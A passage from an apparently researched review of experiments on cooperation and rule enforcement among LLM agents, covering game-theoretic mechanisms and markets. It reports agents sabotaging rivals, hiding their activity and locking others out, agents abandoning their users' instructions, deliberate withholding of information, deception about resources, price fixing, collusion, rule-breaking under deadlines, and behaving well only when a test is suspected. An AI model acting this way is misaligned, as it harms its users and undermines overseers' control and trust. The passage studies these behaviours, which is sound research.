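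Other experiments also find that AI models cooperate often but adjust poorly to circumstances. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of decisions with a fixed partner and in 29% when their partners kept changing, as one would expect if they cared whether others would cooperate in return. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, and their cooperation rates stayed high or rose when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round, whether or not its partners changed.

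Such habits can also harm the agent's owner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with a generous partner through the last round of a game, while GPT-5.2 reliably defected at the end and Gemini 3's choice depended on the circumstances. A rival who knows which model it faces could therefore time its own defection to its advantage.

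### Help that costs nothing

In the dilemmas so far, an agent had to give something up to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that gave up nothing by cooperating. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for a piece or send one at no cost, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each finished task.

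Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, OpenAI's o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out whether agents were unwilling to help or just bad at the work, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program made all the requests, and the agents still had to choose whether to answer. In the other, a program answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of the program's 204.

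| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The three OpenAI models in the table did very well once they no longer had to decide whether to help, so they clearly understood the task. o3's written reasoning suggests that it withheld information deliberately. About 39% of its private notes discussed holding information back or using it as leverage, although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

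The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of the requests it received, yet it completed only a third as many tasks when the program made the requests. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why automated requests would make a helpful agent perform so much worse. o3-mini may have coped badly with the number of requests.

A small payment for each piece shared, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which was already high. The agents were assigned the same goal, so the failures to cooperate cannot come from a conflict between owners. Some models seem to have treated the task as a competition, although it did not call for one.

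### Agents that get in one another's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which three agents had orders that could not all be carried out. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use. In each run, all three agents were copies of the same Claude model. The researchers did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

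With every model tested, the agents soon took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They undid one another's changes, disguised their own activity and in many runs locked the others out of the system. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement at all, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The Mythos 5 agents worked out that they had received conflicting orders, and in many of the successful runs they apologised, removed what they had planted and asked for a human to decide.

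The agents made truces after sabotaging one another, and some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before reversing course. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the software performed best, and the losers stopped following their own users' instructions. One agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its version. All three users would probably have wanted the losing agents to stand down if they had known of one another. In a dispute where each user wanted to win, the same behaviour might look like disloyalty.

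The second experiment was closer to a social dilemma. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. An agent that repeats its request more often may get ahead, but if all of them do so, the system clogs up. The agents quickly flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to conformity. Copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same choice, so they all act at once on a bad idea that only a few people might have tried. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Similar agents can also easily agree on something harmful, as Anthropic's seller agents did when they fixed prices. The queue figures come from a single run, so they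 show how badly things can go but not how often.

### A town whose rules nobody enforced

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let agents live together for much longer, running five copies of a simulated town with ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could work, talk, trade, vote on laws and commit crimes such as theft, assault and arson. All of them saw the same rules against crime and deception. In each of four towns, one model ran all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), who later rebuilt the simulation, note in *Guardrails Between Agents* that reports to the town's police station had no effect and no crime was punished.

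The table shows what happened in the four single-model towns, with each model's crime rate in the mixed town for comparison. Each crime rate is the share of all actions that were crimes. The table includes only deceptions that the researchers could confirm from the town's records.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crime rate | Crime rate in mixed town | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
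| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |

Claude's agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals, approved nearly everything and committed no crimes. They also had the most confirmed deceptions, which a count of crimes alone would miss. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, while the records showed that it had credits to spare. Gemini's agents all survived, although crimes kept accumulating until the end. Grok's agents were all dead within four days.

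Hyland-Wood and colleagues found in the published logs that the agents appear to have died from running out of energy, so the results are not good evidence that peaceful models thrive and violent ones destroy themselves. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes and died anyway. Crime also brought the criminal nothing of value. The town therefore tested whether agents follow rules they have little reason to break, which is easier than cooperating when it requires a sacrifice.

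The results may also depend on chance and on which characters are in the town. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each town several times with similar broad outcomes, but they report only one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the experiment as one run per model. In the rebuilt town, three runs with identical rules and a newer Grok model produced between 0 and 33 crimes each. In a later set of runs, one of the ten characters committed 90% of the crimes. Its profile includes an instruction to stir up conflict through physical confrontation.

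In the table, Grok's crime rate falls from 4.6% in the town where every agent ran on Grok to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But Gemini played the quarrelsome character in the mixed town, which may account for part of the fall. Only three agents there ran on Grok, too few to separate the influence of neighbours from luck.

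### Do newer models cooperate better?

Anthropic's results give the clearest reason to think so. Besides the increase in truces, Anthropic found improvement when up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced hundreds of conflicting changes that they never combined. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only the newer Sonnet 5 both shared files and finished most of what it started. In another test, groups of four had to pool facts that each member held separately. Mythos 5's groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups.

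In most of these tests the agents had a common goal or had misunderstood one another, and greater intelligence helps with both. The trend is much less favourable when one agent gains at another's expense. GPT-4o cooperated more than its successors in both Tewolde and colleagues' games and Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas. In the latter, its cooperation rate was 79%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 59% for GPT-5.2. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, had a rate of 77%, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 9%. Cobben and colleagues found no steady relationship between a model's capability and the outcomes it achieved.

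Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.16), but they had only eight models, all from 2025. With so few models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so their data are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini does show that a more capable model can be less helpful than a weaker one.

Anthropic concludes that a tendency to cooperate is separate from other capabilities, since its stronger models could also use force more quickly. Which company made a model seems to predict its behaviour better than the model's general ability does. Claude models did well in several of these studies, while OpenAI's models varied widely from one generation to the next. Developers' training choices could explain this pattern, but none of the experiments varied the training to test this. Progress by one developer also gives little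 assurance about other developers' agents.

### From test games to real use

These percentages don't predict how often agents will fail in practice. Cobben and colleagues selected scenarios because they were dilemmas. Nobody knows what share of real encounters between agents are dilemmas, or what owners usually tell their agents about other people's interests. A single sentence about those interests changed the results more than many differences between models did.

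Most of the experiments also put copies of one model together. Agents on the open internet will more often meet agents built on other models, and Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups show that two habits that each work on their own can produce bad results together. Short games may also mislead. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see when choosing. In one set of results, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one round and 25% when it saw 80, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both cases. An agent that remembers months of dealings could behave quite differently from one in a ten-round test.

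A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs of such suspicion and found them in 0.34% of the samples. This low rate is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Simulated worlds leave out things that might help, such as owners who notice trouble and step in, or customers who go elsewhere. They are also much smaller than real deployments. The job queue failed because many agents made the same reasonable-looking choice together, and a test with two agents would not have revealed this. Several studies also used cheaper models. Akkil and colleagues warn that the developers' best models might have behaved differently in their towns, though companies that deploy many agents may well choose cheaper models too.

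## Which arrangements make cooperation pay, and how well do they work?

Owners can make an agent defect by telling it to maximise its own points, so a marketplace open to everyone cannot rely on agents being inclined to cooperate. Its operator can instead change the payoff from defecting. Tewolde and colleagues compared four cooperation mechanisms that do this: repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts. All four leave each party free to defect, and none brings in outside money.

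The examples below use the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 units, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

### Repetition

Suppose A and B play repeatedly, and after each round another follows with probability δ (delta). Both use a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until either one defects and then defect in every later round.

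If A defects, it gains 1 unit immediately, because it gets 3 instead of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2. On average δ/(1 − δ) more rounds follow, so A does no better by defecting as long as

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting once, divided by the difference between a lone defector's payoff and the payoff from mutual defection. With the payoffs here, it is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. If δ is 0.8, four more rounds follow on average, so a defector gains 1 unit and then loses 4 over those rounds.

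The threat is believable because once both players have switched to defecting, neither gains by switching back alone. But it works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because neither can be punished afterward. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

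### Reputation

Agents that meet a new partner each round cannot punish a cheat themselves, so the cheat's later partners have to do it. If every agent can see its partner's record and refuses to cooperate with known cheats, a cheat again loses 1 unit in each later round, and the threshold is still one half.

But punishing can damage the punisher's own reputation. Suppose B meets C, who has cheated someone else. B can punish C by defecting, which even saves B 1 unit in that round, but B's record now contains a defection. If B's next partner sees only what B did, it may take B for a cheat and defect in turn. B might therefore prefer to cooperate with C and leave the punishing to others, which game theorists call second-order free riding. If everyone does this, cheats go unpunished and again gain more than they would by cooperating.

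One solution is to show B's next partner who B was playing against at the time. Under a norm called Standing, players lose their good reputation only if they defect against someone who still has one. B can then punish C without losing its good reputation. But to apply this norm, an agent needs to know the history of its partner's partners, and of their partners before them.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives player A's result.

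| | B delegates | B cooperates on its own | B defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates on its own** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects on its own** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Because the mediator cooperates only when it controls both moves, A earns at least as much by delegating as by defecting, whatever B does, and earns more if B delegates too.

### Contracts

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a player who defects must pay 1.5 units to a player who cooperates. If A cooperates and B defects, B gives A 1.5 of its 3 units and keeps the other 1.5. If both defect, neither owes anything.

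| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now earns half a unit more by cooperating, whatever B does, so cooperating is its dominant strategy, as it was with the fine of 1.5 units in the first section. When both cooperate, no money changes hands.

The contract takes effect only if both sign. Signing is safe for A because nothing changes if B refuses, and if B signs, A ends up with 2 units instead of 1. The joint signature matters because payments that each player promises separately do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite. Letting one player commit to a move first, or having an adviser recommend moves to both, doesn't help either, because each player still does best by defecting.

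### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, each mechanism lets self-interested players reach the better outcome's payoffs in an equilibrium without empty threats. This means that nobody would gain by abandoning the plan, even after someone else had broken it. For repetition and reputation, the theorem requires another round to be likely enough, and reputation also needs the longer records described above. If agents see only their partner's own record, a weaker version of the theorem still gives a cooperative equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

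The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that it will happen. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, as long as the players also reject any contract. If A expects B to refuse to sign and then defect, A cannot do better than refusing and defecting too.

The second section's model of copying shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose some agents use grim trigger and the rest always defect, with δ at 0.8, so a pair plays five rounds on average. The amounts below are the first agent's earnings in each pairing.

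| Pairing | Average total |
|---|---|
| Grim trigger against grim trigger | 10 |
| Grim trigger against a defector | 4 |
| A defector against grim trigger | 7 |
| A defector against a defector | 5 |

If the share of grim-trigger agents is x, they earn 4 + 6x on average and the defectors earn 5 + 2x. The grim-trigger agents spread if x is above one quarter and die out if it is below. Repetition can therefore preserve cooperation that already exists, but a few cooperators among many defectors may never establish it.

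### How the mechanisms performed

Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms on the six models and four dilemmas from the previous section, again telling each agent to maximise its own points. In the repetition and reputation tests, δ was 0.8 and agents could see the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the experimenters' software carried out the winning design. Scores run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates.

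| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from the same replicator dynamics that eliminated GPT-4o when there was no mechanism. In the contract example above, a cooperator always scores half a unit more than a defector, so selection removes defectors. The researchers could not run the calculation for reputation, because an agent's results under that mechanism depend on a whole sequence of partners.

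The near-perfect scores come from populations in which the models that handle a mechanism badly have almost disappeared. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85. Selection also started from only six general-purpose models, so the scores don't measure how a mechanism would fare against an agent built to exploit it.

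### Why equally sound mechanisms gave unequal results

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but each agent still has to find it and expect the others to do the same. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs explicitly, so an agent choosing its move only has to compare a few numbers.

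A group also needs only one good contract, and 81% of the contracts proposed in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the three-player common pot would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and sometimes better. Good mediators were common too, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

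Repetition scored 0.59 on average, but its scores varied widely between games. It scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game, but only 0.33 in the common pot and 0.36 in the game where two sellers undercut each other. Several models defected in the first round of the two low-scoring games, so there was little cooperation for the threat of retaliation to protect. Another problem in the common pot is that a player who punishes one free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong.

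The reputation mechanism required the most interpretation, which the agents did poorly. In their reasoning, they expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of cases, far more often than under the other mechanisms. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A good record therefore brought little benefit, so agents had much less reason to build one.

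The longer records, which the theory requires to protect punishers, lowered the score further. Tewolde thinks the agents may have struggled partly because they had no way to agree on how to read a record. A system that simply labelled each agent as in good or bad standing might do much better. The results rank particular designs, so they are only weak evidence that reputation in general is worse than contracts.

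Even when the average is high, the gains can be divided unequally. In the common pot game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 units, less than the 1 unit it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues note that it could be "overly nice" under contracts. An owner might reasonably object to an agent that accepts such contracts.

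### Programs that can read each other

Mediation and contracts need an outsider to carry them out. Computer programs might not need one, because a program can make its behaviour depend on the other program's code. Suppose players A and B each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

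The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four works published between 1984 and 2004 describe this program. If both players submit it, each gets 2 units. A player who switches to a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and have no contract. But the program would defect even against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code.

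A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that two programs like these can cooperate, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will.

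The explanation is a theorem that the logician Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone who reads the code can verify this conditional. The statement therefore has a proof by Löb's theorem, and the programs will find it and cooperate if they search far enough.

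Such a program cooperates only after proving that its partner will, so a defector cannot exploit it. A more trusting version cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that when the two versions meet, the cautious one defects and gets 3 units while the trusting one cooperates and gets nothing. The programs are mirror images, so they must make opposite choices, and the cautious one cannot be the one that cooperates because it never cooperates with a defector.

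Duclaux and colleagues also showed that transparency achieves nothing if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. The stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This is a serious obstacle for LLM agents, which usually cannot see another model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and can only observe how it responds to questions. A model that recognises a test could cooperate during the test and defect in real interactions.

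Partial transparency can still help if it reveals something a defector cannot fake. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much selection favoured. They consider this dangerous when AI systems are supposed to check one another, because cooperation would then be collusion.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried the idea with language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Leading models could read a strategy's code and predict with up to 88% accuracy whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The researchers then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs that received each other's code and played ten-round games, and the agents could rewrite their programs after each game.

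The programs used the other side's code most in the first game. After that, the agents relied mainly on what had happened in earlier games, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies that returned cooperation for cooperation. The ordinary effects of repetition may therefore explain much of their success. Selection also gave cooperators no clear advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents told to cooperate was stable, but so was one told to deceive. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take some at the other's expense, agents told only to maximise their own score replaced both.

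### Agents that know they are alike

Two agents, A and B, running on the same model may make the same choice without reading any code. Suppose A believes B will match A's choice with probability s and will otherwise defect. If A cooperates, it expects 2s units. If A defects, B defects either way and A gets 1 unit. So cooperating is better for A if s is above one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because A's choice is evidence about what B will do. It is unsound under causal decision theory, because A's choice does not cause B's, and A gets 1 unit more by defecting whatever B does. The dispute mostly doesn't matter in practice for two people, who rarely have strong grounds to think they will decide alike, but copies of one AI system often have such grounds.

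Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own. Each model's goal was still to maximise its own points. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperating, which lowered the calculated threshold for cooperation to 20% or 10%, most of the models they retested began to cooperate at lower similarity, roughly as predicted.

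The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, reasoning that two agents who reason identically will both conclude that defecting is dominant. The same fact, that both agents reason identically, led other models to cooperate, so this kind of cooperation depends on which decision theory an agent has learned in training.

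In these first tests, the researchers made up the percentages. To obtain real ones, Kundu and colleagues compared how pairs of models answered questions from existing tests. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is somewhat worse than the earlier study's results for the same game, which were 77% for repetition, 83% for mediation and 84% for contracts, although the two studies used different models. The researchers rank similarity just above mediation, but they compare it with mediation's 70% average over four dilemmas.

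It is still the best case for cooperation in a single encounter without an outside enforcer, since 72% is far above what the same kind of agent achieves without a mechanism. But the experiments also showed several ways it can fail.

Cooperation fell sharply in the three-player common pot, where only Gemini 3 Flash, of the five models tested, cooperated at high rates. If two partners each independently have a 50% chance of following A's lead, the chance that both do is only 25%. Wording also affected cooperation. Gemma 4 stopped cooperating when the researchers described the agents as 10% different instead of 90% similar, although it still cooperated with a partner described as 0% different.

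The most worrying failure is that agents often relied on similarity scores without considering whether they meant anything. In some tests, the researchers told agents that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which contain no information about how an agent will treat its partner. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models that judged similarity for themselves also tended to overestimate it. On a difficult expert exam where their answers differed widely, the models rated one another as highly similar after reading each other's explanations.

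A dishonest agent could advertise a high similarity score and then defect, leaving its partner with nothing, as in the original dilemma. Similarity can support cooperation safely only if someone measures it honestly, using behaviour that predicts what the agents will do in the game they are playing.

### Someone has to make it binding

In the experiments with contracts, software transferred the payments automatically, so no agent could refuse to pay. Outside a laboratory, a defector might keep its 3 units and refuse to pay the 1.5 units it owes. As with the fine in the first section, the average payment has to exceed the 1 unit that an agent gives up by cooperating, so the chance of collecting the 1.5 units must be above two thirds. If the chance is lower, defecting is again the better choice for each player, even under a signed contract.

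Mediation similarly depends on an outsider. The mediator has to follow its announced rule, and a player who has delegated must not be able to take back the move. If A could take back its move and defect after the mediator had committed B to cooperating, A would get 3 units. Programs that read each other also need assurance that the code they see is the code that will run.

Repetition needs the least outside enforcement, because the players carry out the threat of retaliation themselves. It reached 0.99 after selection. It still requires each player to see what the other did and to expect enough further rounds. Retaliation does little to deter an agent that can change its name after cheating, or that stands to win so much in one round that later rounds no longer matter.

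Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each arrangement, stating what infrastructure it requires and how it has failed in tests. Contracts and mediators require an enforcer that can hold the parties to their agreement and won't abuse its power. The owner of a marketplace can be the enforcer for the agents that trade there. Rival companies or states would first have to agree on one.

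## When rules are enforced on AI agents, does prevention or punishment work?

An enforcer can prevent a forbidden action by making it impossible, or punish whoever takes it. In experiments with LLM agents, prevention has stopped the actions it covered. Punishment has sometimes worked well and sometimes had no visible effect. Its effect seems to depend largely on how often the enforcer catches a breach and whether the penalty affects anything the agent is trying to achieve.

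### How large a penalty has to be

An agent that decides by its average payoff obeys a rule if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Under the deterrence condition, the expected penalty for a breach must exceed the gain from it. If the gain is 1 unit, a 40% chance of a penalty requires a penalty above 2.5 units, and a 90% chance requires one above about 1.1. The chance of a penalty usually depends on several steps. For instance, if victims report half of all breaches and the enforcer can prove 80% of those reports, the chance is 40%.

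The condition assumes an agent that responds to penalties. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* with twelve models acting as purchasing assistants, which were told to watch costs. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a regulation required a certified supplier, and those charged at least $5,200. Breaking the rule could therefore save $2,400. A fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit would not deter an agent that only minimised costs. A fine of $7,200 would deter it if the chance of an audit was above one third, and the prompt described that audit as "likely".

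Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like such an agent once the prompt mentioned a fine. It obeyed in 34% of trials with the small fine and in all of them with the large one. It had obeyed in every trial when the prompt simply stated the rule as a command, so the small fine reduced obedience. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the command in every trial, with or without the small fine. Each of these figures comes from at most 25 trials.

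Other information in the prompt also affected compliance. When the rule was worded more neutrally and carried a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% after the prompt mentioned that another company had paid a fine. An urgent deadline lowered compliance. With the deadline and the same wording and fine, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time.

*Law in Silico* (2025) also found that simulated crime rates fell when punishment seemed more severe, so some models do respond to penalties. In the purchasing experiment, though, the company would have paid the fine, and the agents were told to save the company money. An agent with a different goal might ignore the same fine.

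### Prevention and punishment in the same town

The most direct comparison comes from a November 2026 paper by Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the company CoordX. They used their rebuilt version of the Emergence World town and ran all ten agents on a Grok model. The agents had 39 tools, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers conducted four studies, totaling 79 runs, and fixed their hypotheses and methods before the main runs of each study.

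CoordX's software logs every action as a digitally signed entry in a shared record, and can check the entry against a rule before the action takes effect. In eight runs of the first two studies, the software blocked all 124 attempts to use the crime tools, and no crimes took place. Signing the actions without any rule did not reduce crime. In another version, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A ban on an action therefore has to cover its substitutes too.

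Punishment was much less effective than prevention. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the offender was penalized if the report succeeded. At first, agents had to walk to the police station to make a report, and few did. The runs with punishment had 267 and 260 crimes, depending on the kind of proof, compared with 191 in the runs with no enforcement. Agents could later report from anywhere. The table shows the totals for five runs with each kind of proof.

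| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Successful reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Crimes against agents who had reported one | 15 | 17 |

Anchor, the character whose profile calls for conflict, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The penalties had no visible effect on what it did next. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

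Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that agents follow their prompts and profiles more than they respond to consequences. But their own estimate suggests that the penalties were too small to deter anyone. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of "influence", a score that raised its pay, and a successful report cost it 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes. With the signed record, the expected cost was

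0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points.

With witnesses, whose reports of intimidation had a 48.6% chance of success, it was about 34. In both cases, the expected gain from breaking the rule exceeded the expected penalty. To deter intimidation at that reporting rate, the penalty would have had to exceed roughly 240 points with the signed record and 500 with witnesses. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss, so a larger penalty might have failed too, though the experiment can't show whether it would have.

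The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when the record supplied the proof. The prompt in those runs also stated that a reported crime was always proven, so that statement may have deterred the agents as much as the record did. There were five runs in each condition, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

The study also covers only one model family and one dominant offender, and its runs lasted only two or three days of game time. Two of the three authors designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed its system of rules, although they published every run. Prevention led to zero crimes because of how the software works, so that result should hold for any model that cannot attack the software. These agents had no means of attacking it. Punishment's failure depends on who was punished and how much, so it may not carry over to other agents.

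### Regulators, courts and mediators in markets

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had far more success with punishment. In their market, two AI-run firms each decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could not talk, but they often divided the market so that each dominated one product. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. One had no rules, one included a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and one had a regulator, a program that checked the firms' output every round. The regulator issued warnings, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm.

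Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with the regulator. With GPT-5 Mini, there was more collusion under the ban than without rules.

The conditions for deterrence were much better here than in the town. The regulator read public data, so it didn't need a victim to complain, and its fines reduced the profit that the agents were told to maximise. However, it looked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms that colluded in some other way could have escaped both the regulator and the researchers' measure. The regulator also sent the firms regular notices about their status and how to improve it, which may account for part of the effect.

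*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several institutions in one market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. After round 50, the researchers began adding simple programs that always cheated, reaching 16 by round 151. The table shows the average honest agent's earnings in five of the eight conditions.

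| Institution | What it did | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carried out the trade if both sides delegated it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Public regulator | Warned, fined and then suspended repeat cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Left agents to warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
| Court | Fined a cheat if another agent paid to complain | 206 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | Let an agent pay 1 unit to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

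Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. The mediator did prevent it, since neither side could cheat once both had delegated. But the added cheating programs could not respond to a penalty, so punishment could not deter them. The court and private sanctions had also done badly in the first 50 rounds, before any of these programs arrived. Ng and Shen blame filing fees and agents who left the punishing to others. That explains why these institutions did little good, but not why agents earned so much less than with no institution. Chance may partly explain the gap, because each condition was run only once.

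Honest agents also earned less with binding contracts than with no institution (1,130), although contracts and mediation had been the most effective mechanisms in Tewolde and colleagues' simple games. In this market, agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with no institution.

### Do agents punish one another?

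Private sanctions work only if some agents will pay to punish others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they will. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a common-pot game, each choosing one of two groups every round. Members of the sanctioning group could pay 1 token to make another member lose 3 or gain 1. The other group had no such options.

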